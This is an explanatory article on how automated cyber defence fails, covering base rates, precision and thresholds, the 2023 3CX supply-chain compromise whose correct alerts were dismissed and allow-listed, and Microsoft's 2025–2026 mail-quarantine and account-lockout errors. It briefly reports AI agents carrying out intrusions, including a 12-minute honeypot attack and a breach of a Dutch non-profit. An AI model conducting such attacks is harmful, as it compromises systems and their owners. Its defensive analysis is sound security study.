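# Failure modes of AI-driven cyber defence: false positives, false negatives and automated containment errors

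## How automated cyber defence works and how it can be wrong

Automated cyber defence uses software to detect attacks on computers and networks. The software reads records of activity on an organisation's machines and passes the few that look like an attack to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors the organisation's systems and responds to intrusions. Some software can also act against an attack without waiting for a person, by quarantining a file, locking an account or cutting a computer off from the network.

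An automated cyber defence system can mistake legitimate activity for an attack (a false positive, or false alarm), or treat a real attack as harmless or miss it entirely (a false negative). If the system also acts on what it detects, the action can go wrong too. The fault often lies in a hand-written rule, in the software that connects the parts, or with the person who reviewed the alert, though press accounts tend to blame "the AI" for all of these errors. Identifying the source matters because retraining a model does not fix a broken rule.

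### One event, from log entry to containment

Suppose that at 2:14 a.m. a program starts on a payroll clerk's laptop, under an administrator's account, and connects to a dozen other computers. Either an intruder with a stolen password or the IT department's overnight software update could produce this pattern.

The laptop runs endpoint detection and response software (EDR), which watches a single computer for signs of attack and can act against them. It logs the time, the program, the account and the connections. A device without EDR produces no such entry, and later detectors cannot make up for the missing data, so an attack there can be a false negative even when no detector makes a mistake. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes espionage groups that establish themselves on routers and remote-access gateways because those devices usually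 lack EDR (Kutscher, 2026). One of their tools stayed in place for nearly 400 days, far longer than the 90 days for which organisations commonly keep logs.

The entry then goes from the laptop to a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from many sources and raises alerts from them. Most failures at this stage are in how logs are delivered and formatted. A connector may stop forwarding logs, or a vendor may rename a field so that a rule looking for the old name no longer matches. The detector then misses attacks it would have caught a week earlier, even though the detector itself hasn't changed.

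Next the detector checks the entry against a rule or computes a score for it. A rule can be too broad or too narrow, and a learned model can misclassify the event. If the rule matches or the score passes a threshold, the software raises an alert, assigns it a severity and merges it with duplicates. It also applies exceptions that staff have written to suppress known nuisance alerts. A sensible exception for the update program can also suppress the alert when an intruder uses that program.

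The alert then goes to triage, a first review that either closes it as harmless or escalates it for investigation. An analyst looking at the 2:14 alert would check whether anyone had scheduled an update for that night. Language models increasingly do this review instead. Both analysts and models can close an alert about a real attack or escalate one about a harmless job. Analysts who see mostly false alarms also become quick to dismiss the next alert, which is known as alert fatigue.

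The last stage is containment, which can mean isolating a machine, locking an account, blocking a domain or quarantining a file. It can fail even when the earlier stages worked. The command may reach the wrong machine, lock a shared account that a warehouse's systems depend on, or arrive after the intruder has moved on. If the alert was false, containment causes damage even when it works as intended, for example by interrupting a legitimate software update across a dozen computers.

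The stages do not always come in this order. EDR software often blocks or quarantines at the moment of detection, before anyone has seen an alert. Triage happens afterwards, when a reviewer can at most undo a mistake.

### Four kinds of detector

Signature detection is one of the two oldest approaches, both of which date back to the 1980s. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes it as deciding in advance what behaviour is undesirable and looking for it. A signature may be the fingerprint of a known malicious file or a hand-written rule such as "an office program starts a command shell". Signatures are fast, and an analyst can read one and see why it fired, but they are weak against anything new. In tests that a US laboratory ran for the military research agency DARPA, signature-based detectors caught a much smaller share of the attacks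 that were new to them.

Anomaly detection software learns what is normal for a user or a machine and flags departures from it, so it can in principle catch an attack that nobody has described. But it can also flag harmless behaviour, and an employee who travels or changes jobs will look unusual for weeks. Axelsson also noted that an attacker might gradually train the system to treat the intrusion as normal.

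A classifier learns from labelled examples, such as malicious and harmless files, and then gives each new file a score. It can detect a variant of a known attack that an exact signature would miss. How well it does this depends on how closely the training examples resemble the data it later scores. The score seldom comes with a reason that an analyst can check.

Language-model agents are the newest kind. A large language model receives an alert, calls tools to search logs or look up an account, writes a conclusion and may then order containment. It usually works from the output of the other three kinds and does work that analysts used to do. It can weigh context that no rule anticipated, such as an email announcing the update. It also reads text that outsiders wrote, and it can act on a wrong conclusion within seconds.

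Real products combine these methods. An "AI-powered" alert may depend on a classifier's score, a hand-written rule about when that score matters, and a list of exceptions.

### Four outcomes and the base rate

Any decision to alert or not has one of four outcomes. For example, a network might record 1,000,000 events a day, of which 20 are malicious, and use a detector that finds 95% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones.

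| | Malicious event | Legitimate event |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | True positive: 19 | False positive: about 1,000 |
| No alert | False negative: 1 | True negative: about 998,980 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the defence detects, here 19 out of 20, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate events that it flags, here 0.1%. Precision is the share of alerts that concern real attacks, here 19 out of about 1,019, or about 1.9% (roughly one in 54).

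Overall accuracy is a nearly worthless measure of a detector when attacks are very rare. A detector with 95% recall and a 0.1% error rate on legitimate events classifies 99.9% of all events correctly, but if only 0.002% of events are malicious, a detector that never raised an alert would be correct 99.998% of the time.

The explanation is the base rate, the share of all observed events that are malicious. Write I for "the event is part of an intrusion", A for "the detector raises an alert" and ¬ for "not". In this notation, which *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) also uses, recall is P(A|I), the probability of an alert given an intrusion, and the false-positive rate is P(A|¬I). A vendor can measure both in a laboratory. The analyst needs the reverse, P(I|A), the probability of an intrusion given an alert, which is precision. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

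P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [ P(I) × P(A|I) + P(¬I) × P(A|¬I) ]

The numerator is the share of all events that are true alerts, and the denominator adds the share that are false alerts. With the figures above, true alerts make up 0.00002 × 0.95 = 0.000019 of all events. False alerts make up 0.99998 × 0.001, or about 0.001, which is roughly fifty times as much.

In odds form, the rule is that the odds that an alert is real equal the odds that any event is malicious, multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate. Before the alert, the odds are 1 to 49,999. The detector multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.001 = 950, which raises them to about 1 to 53. For precision to reach 50%, the multiplier has to be 49,999. With recall at 95%, that requires a false-positive rate of 0.95 / 49,999, or about 0.002%, which means 19 false alarms a day instead of the current 1,000. Better recall would hardly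 help, because even if the detector found all 20 malicious events, precision would rise to just under 2%.

Axelsson brought this argument to intrusion detection from medicine, where the base-rate fallacy was already familiar. His first example is a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a test for it is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. He then considers a small site with a few tens of workstations, a million log records a day and two intrusions that touch ten records each, which gives the same base rate as above. He calculated that even with perfect recall, a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 yields a precision of 66%. Cutting recall to 70% lowers precision only to about 58%. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system far more than the ability to recognise attacks.

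Axelsson then compared this requirement with the published test results of his day. Several detectors had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, and the anomaly detectors did worst. Those systems are no longer in use, but the formula does not depend on how a detector works. He also expected the base rate of intrusions to fall, because faster computers write more log records and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly. More than two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that the field still had no clear understanding of what a "low" false alarm rate is.

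The threat-hunting team at CrowdStrike, a US company that sells EDR software, picks out more than 14 million leads a day for further analysis and sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year, according to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* (2026). That is one notification for roughly 142,000 leads. The ratio shows how much sorting is needed to get from raw signals to likely attacks, but it does not measure precision, because one intrusion can generate many leads.

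Missed attacks are harder to notice than false alarms. In the example, the missed attack is one of nearly a million events that raised no alert, and nobody reviews them all to find it. The detector is almost always right when it raises no alert, and would be even if its recall were poor. Organisations see false positives every day but usually discover a false negative only through its consequences, if at all. They therefore know more about their defences' false alarms than about the attacks those defences miss, which probably skews their complaints to vendors too.

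### What the alert threshold can and cannot do

One way to reduce the thousand false alarms is to make the detector less sensitive, but it then misses more malicious events. Most classifiers and anomaly detectors produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which the score becomes an alert. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that a higher threshold cuts the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.002% and recall from 95% to 60%. The SOC now receives about 32 alerts a day, of which 12 are real, so precision rises from 1.9% to 37.5%. However, the detector now misses eight malicious events a day instead of one.

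The trade-off between false positives and false negatives is unavoidable because some legitimate events score higher than some malicious ones, so any threshold will misclassify some events. Engineers show this trade-off with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. Every ROC curve runs from 0% on both measures, when the detector flags nothing, to 100% on both, when it flags everything. Changing the threshold moves the detector along its curve but does not change the curve itself.

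Hand-written rules involve the same trade-off, even though they don't produce a score. Axelsson pointed out that the designer of a signature sets the balance by choosing how general to make it. A broader signature catches more variants of an attack but also flags more innocent behaviour.

To reduce both kinds of error at once, the defence needs information that better separates intrusions from legitimate activity. In the example of the laptop at 2:14, the update and the intrusion may look identical if the detector uses only the program, the account and the hour, and then no threshold can separate them. The IT department's schedule would distinguish them, as would a record that the administrator's account had signed in an hour earlier from an unfamiliar device. A better model can extract more from the same logs, but any fixed set of measurements has a best achievable trade-off curve between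 the two kinds of error, and improving on that curve requires new measurements.

Microsoft's Digital Defense Report (2026) argues that combining signals from computers, identities, email and networks can reveal attacks that don't show up in any one of them. Microsoft sells products that do this, but the reasoning holds regardless. The signals do have to be analysed together, because five data sources that each raise their own alerts will mostly give the SOC five streams of false alarms.

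### False-positive rates with different denominators

Published false-positive rates often can't be compared directly because they use different denominators. The detector in the example could be given three different rates on the same kind of traffic. It flags 0.1% of legitimate events, but false alarms make up 98% of its alerts, which is one minus the precision. An evaluator might instead run test episodes, each a simulated stretch of normal work, and report the share with at least one false alarm. That share would be 63% if each episode contained 1,000 legitimate events and the errors were independent.

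A false-positive rate per event depends on what counts as an event. Axelsson grouped his million log records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 meant one false alarm a day. The same rate applied to single records would have meant ten. He had to rescale the DARPA test results to compare them with his requirement, because they assumed 66,000 events a day. He could not be certain how many records made up each DARPA event. He called this the unit of analysis problem and admitted that he had partly avoided it.

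Recall has the same weakness. An intrusion that leaves ten suspicious records gives the detector ten chances to catch it, so a system can miss most malicious records and still catch most intrusions. For a SOC, the most useful figures are usually the number of false alarms per day, the size of the network, and the number of whole intrusions missed.

Test results also depend on the quality of the legitimate traffic. Axelsson suspected that the DARPA tests made the detectors look better than they were because the attacks changed between training and testing while the background traffic did not. A detector that defined normal behaviour too narrowly would pass such a test and then raise large numbers of false alarms in a real office.

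### Why defenders automate anyway

Alert volume is one reason to automate decisions despite such low precision. In the worked example, an alert arrives every 85 seconds, day and night. If each takes ten minutes to triage, a single detector creates about 170 hours of work a day, enough for 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Large providers face far more. *Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2025* (Strazdina, 2025) puts Microsoft's intake at over 100 trillion signals a day. No staff could read that many, so a machine has to do the first sorting.

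The argument for letting machines act on alerts as well as sort them is that attackers move quickly. Attackers' speed is usually measured by breakout time, which CrowdStrike (2026) defines as the period between an intruder's initial access and the move onto another system. In the company's data on criminal intrusions, the average fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) gives the average in CrowdStrike's 2018 report as 1 hour 58 minutes. *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that a second vendor, ReliaQuest, put the 2025 average among its own customers at 34 minutes. Both companies sell faster response, and the measure leaves out intruders who never move to another machine, but the two averages are similar despite coming from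 separate sets of customers. In 29 minutes, the SOC in the worked example would receive about 20 new alerts, nearly all of them false.

Attacks run by AI agents may be even faster. Columbus reports that in July 2026 an AI agent completed a full attack in 12 minutes and 42 seconds on one of Amazon's honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract intruders. A decoy does not try to stop an attack, so this is closer to a top speed than a typical one. CrowdStrike itself is now moving away from breakout time as a metric, and its president told a conference that there was "no gap left to measure".

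Many intrusions are slow on purpose. Kutscher gives a median dwell time, the period an intruder is present before anyone detects it, of 14 days across Mandiant's 2025 investigations and 122 days for espionage cases. Against such intruders, the problem is noticing them at all, and containment that takes one second is no better than containment that takes an hour. Mandiant's most quoted speed figure is the median time for one criminal group to pass its access to another, which fell to 22 seconds. However, these hand-offs occurred in only 9% of the investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and the figure does not measure how quickly intruders spread to new machines.

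An attack can be detected quickly and still go uncontained for hours while people organise a response. On 21 September 2026 attackers broke into the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a non-profit staffed largely by volunteers, and AI agents ran the rest of the attack. Columbus reports the institute's own timings of 19 minutes to detect the intrusion, 19 hours to mount a first response, and another nine hours to contain it. The response was slow partly because the volunteers had to assemble in person. ReliaQuest claims an average containment time of four minutes with automation against 16 hours without. The gap is probably real, but its size may partly reflect which incidents customers are willing to automate.

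Besides reacting faster, defenders can limit an intruder with barriers set up in advance. Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026) reports that the Dutch institute credited the limited damage partly to network segmentation, the division of a network into parts that cannot freely reach each other. Eurasia Review's essay *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* argues that systems should refuse unauthorised requests where the data is stored, before anyone has identified a threat. Such barriers do not depend on telling an attack from a software update, but they do not stop an intruder who has a valid password for the data.

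So most organisations want some automatic containment, and the base rate determines how much they can tolerate. If the detector in the worked example triggered containment at every alert, it would interrupt about 1,000 legitimate activities a day to stop 19 malicious ones. Whether automatic containment is acceptable for a given alert depends on how much harm a wrong containment would do compared with a late one. Wrongly quarantining a single file does far less harm than wrongly locking the account that runs a hospital's pharmacy.

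## A correct alarm dismissed as false: 3CX, 2023

In March 2023, attackers reached customers of 3CX, a maker of business telephone software, through the company's own update. Security products detected the malicious code and automatically quarantined it on many machines a week before anyone announced an attack, but 3CX and many of its customers mistook the alerts for false alarms. The failure was in the human review of the alerts and in the exceptions that some reviewers then wrote.

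3CX's desktop application makes calls over the internet, and the company claimed more than 600,000 customer organisations. BTW Media, drawing on Mandiant's investigation, traces the break-in to 2022, when a 3CX employee installed a compromised trading program on a personal computer. The attackers stole the employee's 3CX password and reached the machines that 3CX uses to build its software, where they added malicious code to the desktop application before 3CX signed and shipped it. This is a supply-chain attack, in which victims receive malicious code from a supplier they trust.

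### From the first alerts to the public warning

On Wednesday 22 March SentinelOne (2023), which sells EDR software, began to see a spike in detections of the 3CX application. The software was reacting to the program's behaviour, not to the fingerprint of a known malicious file, and by default it quarantined the program. Users started reporting the quarantines that day, according to Hencinski's *Security alert* (2023). Other products may have acted earlier. Palo Alto Networks' *3CXDesktopApp Supply Chain Attack* reports that the company's software blocked the application's malicious code at 127 customers between 9 and 30 March.

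Over the following days, moderators on 3CX's forum blamed the alerts on an error by SentinelOne and told customers to contact that company, according to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*. 3CX uploaded the application to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with scores of antivirus engines, and none of them flagged it. Staff repeated the check a few days later and got the same result, the chief executive, Nick Galea, told The Register in remarks reproduced in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023). Meanwhile, many customers and firms that manage security for others decided that the alerts were false and set their security software to allow the application, ReversingLabs reports.

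On 29 March CrowdStrike (2023) announced that the signed application was behaving maliciously and that, in a few cases, an intruder was operating the affected machine by hand. CrowdStrike suspected a North Korean state group. SentinelOne published its own analysis that evening. The next morning 3CX warned its customers, then told them to uninstall the program. On 1 April 3CX published an account of the incident that starts with a third party's reports on 29 March and omits the previous week of alerts.

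The damage from that week is hard to estimate. Galea thought hundreds of thousands of customers had probably downloaded the tampered version, but 3CX's security chief said in ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack* that the malicious files had stayed dormant on the vast majority of systems. The attackers seem to have chosen a few targets from a very large pool. According to BTW Media, the security company Kaspersky found one follow-on backdoor on fewer than ten of the machines it could observe.

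Huntress (2023) and Elastic (2023) both found that the malware also waited about seven days after installation before contacting its operators. A machine that installed the update on 22 March would therefore not have contacted them until about 29 March. If 3CX had withdrawn the release in the first day or two, many customers could have removed it before the attackers could select them as targets.

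### Why the dismissal looked reasonable

The tampered application carried 3CX's valid digital signature. A signature shows that a file has not changed since the key holder signed it, but the attackers had added their code before then. Apple had also checked the Mac version for malware and found none, as the Mac security researcher Patrick Wardle pointed out in CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*.

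The clean VirusTotal result was weak evidence that the application was safe. VirusTotal's engines mostly compare a file's contents with known malware, whereas SentinelOne had flagged the program's behaviour. This malware was new and the attackers had encrypted its main component, so a clean scan was likely whether or not anyone had tampered with the application. Repeating the scan a few days later added little evidence.

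Galea's third reason was that security products had flagged 3CX's software before. He said of internet phone applications in general that "it happens quite frequently". The software's behaviour was also ambiguous. Palo Alto Networks concedes in *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that thousands of legitimate applications load code into memory in the same way, and that its own researchers needed almost a day to work out why its product had blocked this one. The article is marketing, and it dates this discovery to days before CrowdStrike's announcement, but the company's 2023 notice opens with that announcement and mentions no earlier warning to the public.

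Many alerts from one product can have one harmless cause, so the number of complaints was weaker evidence than it appears in hindsight. If the new release had done something unusual that SentinelOne's software misread, every SentinelOne customer who installed it would have seen an alert at about the same time. Detections by unrelated products would have been much stronger evidence. On 30 March, an engineer in a mailing-list thread of Australian network operators was still asking whether anything other than SentinelOne had caught the application (see Jrandombob, 2023, *Critical 3CX Windows/Mac hack*). Another replied with links to reports of detections by Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Sophos and ESET, but cautioned that ESET might have copied SentinelOne's fingerprint of the file.

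### How exceptions turned detections into missed attacks

SentinelOne's software produced a true positive when it first quarantined the 3CX application on a customer's machine. If an administrator then restored the program and added an exception (an allow-list entry), the software could let the same malicious code run without raising an alert. This would count as a false negative, but a better model would not have prevented it, because the software had already detected the attack and the administrator had overridden the detection.

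The damage from an exception depends on how broad it is. An exception for one file's fingerprint stops applying as soon as the vendor ships an update. That is safer but inconvenient, so an administrator may instead exempt a whole folder or everything signed by the publisher. 3CX shipped two tampered Windows versions. An exception for 3CX's signature would have covered both, while one for the first version's fingerprint would not have covered the second. Elastic told users of any security product not to add exceptions for alerts about the 3CX application injecting code into memory.

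Administrators had a strong reason to override the block, because the quarantine had cut off their phones. One Palo Alto Networks customer complained that the product had "demolished" its call centre, which could not make or receive calls for a day. The company says some customers overrode the block and regretted it, but does not name them. ReversingLabs says "many organizations" allowed the application but gives no count, so the number of attacks that got through this way is unknown.

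After the attack became public, Huntress, which provides managed security to smaller businesses, sent 2,783 incident reports about machines with the malicious version. It chose not to isolate those machines automatically because that could have taken phone systems offline. Its customers still had to remove the software themselves. Huntress held back only the containment and kept looking for the attack, whereas an exception can stop both detection and containment.

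Exceptions also cut off evidence, because a customer whose phones work again has no reason to keep posting on the vendor's forum. The vendor may then take the silence as a sign that the problem has gone away. In a later thread on 3CX's forum, *False positive EDR System Alert*, Diniz asked about an ESET alert on a customer's machine. 3CX's staff asked several times which version was installed, then marked the case a false positive because they had received no updates and no similar reports. The alert may well have been harmless, but nobody had established that. Counts of false positives that rely on such labels will include some unresolved alerts.

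### Alert fatigue and what analysts say about it

What happened at 3CX is usually called alert fatigue, but the term covers two problems. Analysts may have more alerts than they have time to read, so they skim or skip some. They may also have learned to expect false alarms, and then they can dismiss a real alert even with plenty of time to study it. That expectation is usually correct, and an analyst who is wrong may not find out for months, so the habit is rarely corrected. Hiring more staff reduces the overload but doesn't change what analysts expect.

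Most of the evidence comes from asking analysts about their work. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in SOCs, who confirmed that their tools produced high rates of false positives, which someone had to check by hand. It then interviewed 21 practitioners about the limitations of their tools and the quality of the alarms. The study collected opinions, so the 99% in its title was not measured from logs.

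Based on the interviews, Alahmadi and colleagues distinguished two kinds of alert that analysts tend to group together as false positives. In a strict false alarm, the tool is wrong about what happened. In a "benign trigger", the tool correctly reports behaviour it was built to find, but the behaviour has a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator running a maintenance script. Most of what practitioners called false positives were benign triggers. A more accurate detector can reduce only the strict false alarms, because recognising a benign trigger requires the analyst to know who did something and why.

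3CX's reasoning mixed up false positives and benign triggers. Galea's remark that phone applications often set off alerts implies that the behaviour was real and normal, which would make the alert a benign trigger. Checking that means asking whether this application had any reason to behave as it did, and 3CX was best placed to answer because it wrote the application. VirusTotal could only show whether other engines considered the file malicious.

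Not every study finds that false positives are a serious burden. For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019), Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed 18 SOC analysts and managers about problems in their work generally. They found disagreements between managers and analysts, but false positives did not emerge as a main problem. According to *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), their position is that false positives do not significantly affect how those SOCs operate.

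The two sets of interviews are more compatible than they look. An analyst who recognises a nightly backup can close the alert in seconds, so false positives can make up nearly all alerts without taking up most of the working day. The researchers also asked different questions, and people asked about alarm quality will tend to talk about bad alarms. Each study had only about 20 participants, too few to show how widespread the problem is. Neither tested the central claim about fatigue, that analysts who see more false alarms go on to miss more attacks. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* gets closer to actual behaviour, because it presents operators with alarms and records their decisions and the reasons they give.

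Figures on uninvestigated alerts come mainly from vendors. In a 2026 survey by Dropzone AI, which sells AI agents that investigate alerts, 55% of alerts were never investigated or validated, and only 2% of organisations said they fully investigated every alert, according to ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*. *Restoring SOC Team Confidence Amid Waves of False Positives* (2025), from Vectra AI, which sells AI-based detection, reports that teams ignore 62% of alerts for lack of capacity. An independent figure would have to come from SOC records, which organisations rarely share, and the few sets that academics have obtained mostly cover only weeks. A large backlog is plausible, but there is little reason to trust the exact percentages.

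The share of uninvestigated alerts is also a poor measure of missed attacks, since many of those alerts are duplicates or trivial. Buying AI does not necessarily reduce that share. British firms in the Dropzone survey reported the highest use of AI in their SOCs but the lowest share of alerts investigated. Dropzone, which sells an alternative, blames AI assistants that only work when an analyst asks them questions.

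### Whether fatigue caused the delay at 3CX

3CX's alert would not have counted among Dropzone's 55%, because 3CX looked into it. Even so, alert fatigue became a common explanation within days. In CRN's *3CX Attack Shows The Dangers Of ‘Alert Fatigue’ For Cybersecurity*, the security chief of Exabeam, a SIEM vendor, said it had played a "crucial role". Expel's security chief, whose company monitors alerts for other businesses, said that many 3CX users had seen security software wrongly flag legitimate programs before. Both were commenting from outside 3CX and work for companies that offer to reduce alert fatigue.

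Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute, a security training college, has less of a stake in the answer and similarly thinks experience can teach defenders that their tools are wrong more often than right. Ullrich (2023), in *Backdoor in 3CX VoIP software*, adds that in the week of the 3CX announcement Microsoft Defender wrongly classified many Zoom links as malicious and flooded security teams with alerts. Those false alarms involved communications software, as the 3CX alarm did, but they can hardly explain a dismissal that had begun the week before.

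The best evidence comes from Galea, who told CyberScoop on 30 March, one day after CrowdStrike's announcement, that similar warnings came up often and that "we didn't take it that seriously". This supports the explanation that staff had learned to expect false alarms. It does not point to overload, since he did not say his staff had been too busy, and they made time to scan the file twice.

The expectation of a false alarm explains the first dismissal better than it explains the following week, when 3CX relied on a test poorly suited to finding new malware and its forum moderators sent people with evidence to another company. ReversingLabs later found that two standard software libraries in the application differed from their normal versions. 3CX could have made the same comparison as soon as the first complaints came in. SentinelOne could see the spike across its whole customer base but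 published nothing until CrowdStrike had done so, although it may have been investigating in the meantime. BTW Media cautions that the private tickets and calls from that week have never been made public, so the public record does not show who at 3CX knew what.

3CX responded mostly by changing its procedures. It admitted that its alert handling "needed significant improvement", opened a dedicated forum for security alerts with round-the-clock monitoring, and gave its support staff more training. The new instructions still tell customers to contact their antivirus vendor first, much as the moderators did in March. Past false alarms probably made 3CX slow to believe the first alert, but staff without alert fatigue could have lost the same week by following the same procedure.

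## Legitimate mail, accounts and certificates treated as threats: Microsoft, 2025 and 2026

In three incidents at Microsoft in 2025 and 2026, software acted on false alarms before anyone could object, whereas at 3CX people had overridden a correct one. Exchange Online held back ordinary business email, Entra ID locked people out of legitimate accounts, and Defender deleted two certificates that much other Windows software relies on. Microsoft supplied both the alarms and the software that acted on them, so a single mistake at the company affected many customers at once. Microsoft did not blame a machine-learning model for any of the three incidents.

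### Exchange Online: a rule that quarantined ordinary mail

Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft 365, checks the web addresses (URLs) in each message. If it classes a message as phishing, an attempt to trick the reader into handing over a password or money, it can quarantine the message outside the recipient's mailbox. At 00:26 UTC on 5 February 2026, an updated URL rule began quarantining legitimate messages. Microsoft's closing notice, *EX1227432* (2026), gives the end of the incident as 14:00 UTC on 12 February, about seven and a half days later.

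Microsoft intended the update to catch new kinds of credential phishing, in which a fake sign-in page collects passwords. A logic error (a mistake in a rule's conditions) made the system classify thousands of legitimate URLs as phishing links, according to *Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026), an article on the company's preliminary post-incident report.

Several parts of Microsoft 365 use the same verdict on a URL, so one wrong verdict had several effects. Exchange quarantined messages that contained the URL, users could not open the link in email or Teams, and administrators received alerts about a "potentially malicious URL click". The clicks may have been real, but the pages were harmless. Such an alert takes time to dismiss because it can mean that an employee has already given a password to a criminal, so someone has to check the account. The alert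 can also seem to confirm the quarantine, although the quarantine, the blocked link and the alert all came from the same verdict.

Appel's *How to protect Microsoft Teams with Microsoft 365 Defender* describes a feature that re-examines Teams messages after delivery. When it identifies one as malicious, it searches the organisation's whole Teams environment for the same evidence and quarantines the matches. This helps against a fast-spreading attack, but a false verdict would quarantine legitimate messages across the organisation just as quickly.

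### Why the recovery took a week

IsDown's *Some users' legitimate email messages may be marked as phishing and quarantined* (2026) preserves Microsoft's successive notices to customers. Microsoft issued the first at 15:32 UTC on 5 February, 15 hours after the rule began to misfire. Heal Security (2026) says the incident began at 10:31 a.m. Eastern time, one minute before that notice, so it seems to have mistaken the time of the announcement for the start of the incident.

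Two hours after the first notice, Microsoft had added the affected URLs to an allow list. Early on 6 February it expected new mail to get through, but on 7 February customers reported further quarantines. An allow list covers only URLs already identified as wrongly flagged, so a faulty rule left in place continues to flag others.

On 9 February Microsoft found a fault in the process for unblocking legitimate URLs, which it had to fix before it could release the quarantined messages. The post-incident report also described bugs in the systems that handle security signatures, which delayed the rollback of the rule. Microsoft confirmed only on 12 February that the incident was no longer trapping new mail, and it released the backlog in stages. Releasing everything at once would have been quicker but risky, because the quarantine also holds real phishing.

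In the meantime, administrators could release messages by hand, but Exchange labelled them "high confidence phishing", which overrides most of a customer's allow settings, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails*. Some organisations sent their mail through other gateways or phoned partners to ask whether messages had arrived.

Microsoft has a reason for limiting such exceptions. In an older notice reproduced by Petri, an IT news site, the company said that users were 30 times as likely to click a link in a high-confidence phishing message when it was in the junk folder as when it was in quarantine. The comparison is a little unfair, because users cannot act on quarantined mail, but the risk is real. The limit also guards against exceptions like those some 3CX customers made. However, when Microsoft's verdict is wrong, a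 customer who knows it is wrong cannot override it.

Microsoft has not disclosed how many users the incident affected. The "thousands" of URLs are a poor guide to that number, because one URL might appear in a single message and another in every invoice a large company sends.

### Was it a rule or a model?

Some coverage blamed artificial intelligence. Rankiteo's *Microsoft Exchange Online Erroneously Flags Legitimate Emails as Phishing* (2026), which reposts an article from the news site Cyber Press, first attributes the incident to a newly deployed anti-spam rule and then gives the root cause as "an overly aggressive machine learning model". It presents the case as a warning about AI-driven security tools.

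Microsoft's early wording may have encouraged this. *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (Okemwa, 2026) quotes the company blaming "ever-evolving criteria", which could describe either a model learning from new mail or staff editing rules. By the evening of 7 February, Microsoft was blaming an updated URL rule, and its post-incident report described faulty heuristic rules, which are rules of thumb for spotting suspicious links. A rule may use a model's score as an input, but Microsoft attributed this fault to the rule's logic.

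Microsoft had blamed a model for incident EX1064599 the year before, in which Exchange Online treated legitimate mail from Gmail accounts as spam from 25 April 2025. It explained that its machine-learning model was misclassifying these messages because they resembled ones used in spam attacks, according to Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam*. Spammers also use Gmail, so features that are common in Gmail spam are common in ordinary Gmail messages too. This kind of error is typical of classifiers and differs from one caused by a mistaken condition in a rule.

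Microsoft fixed the problem by reverting to the previous version of the model, as BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) also reports. It announced the fix on 1 May, a little over six days after the trouble began. Until then, users and administrators may have been able to keep Gmail messages out of the junk folder by creating allow rules, according to the Microsoft notices in Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status* (2025). But not every message went to junk. In a forum post, *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish*, an administrator described one Gmail message that reached one recipient while Exchange quarantined the copy sent to another. A reply cited EX1064599. Different settings for the two recipients or a gradual rollout of the new model could explain the difference.

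The faulty model took slightly less time to fix than the faulty rule, although people can read a rule and might expect it to be easier to repair. Microsoft still had a working older version of the model and could restore it without first working out why the new one had failed, while the rule's rollback ran into other bugs. How quickly a vendor can undo a change depends at least as much on its systems for releasing and rolling back updates as on the kind of detector.

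Only Microsoft can see which of the two causes is behind an incident, because customers see the same symptoms either way. In the same week as the Gmail incident, Exchange Online marked legitimate mail with Adobe links as spam for two days. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reports that Microsoft blamed a model. Hiroshima University's list includes false "malicious URL click" alerts about Adobe links from about the same time. In September 2025, according to Cyber Security News, an anti-spam mechanism misjudged URLs nested inside other URLs, and administrators again received false click alerts. The faulty rule of February 2026 produced the same kind of alert.

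### Entra ID: a precaution that locked healthy accounts

The Entra lockouts of April 2025 did not start with a detector. Employees use Entra ID to sign in to Microsoft 365 and many other programs. After someone signs in, their software receives a refresh token, a stored credential that lets it renew access without asking for the password again. A thief who copies a valid token may be able to use the account.

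Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) reproduces a Microsoft support statement explaining what happened. On Friday 18 April, Microsoft discovered that it had been recording some users' refresh tokens in its internal logs, when it should have logged only the tokens' metadata. It corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens, a sensible precaution that should at worst have required the users to sign in again.

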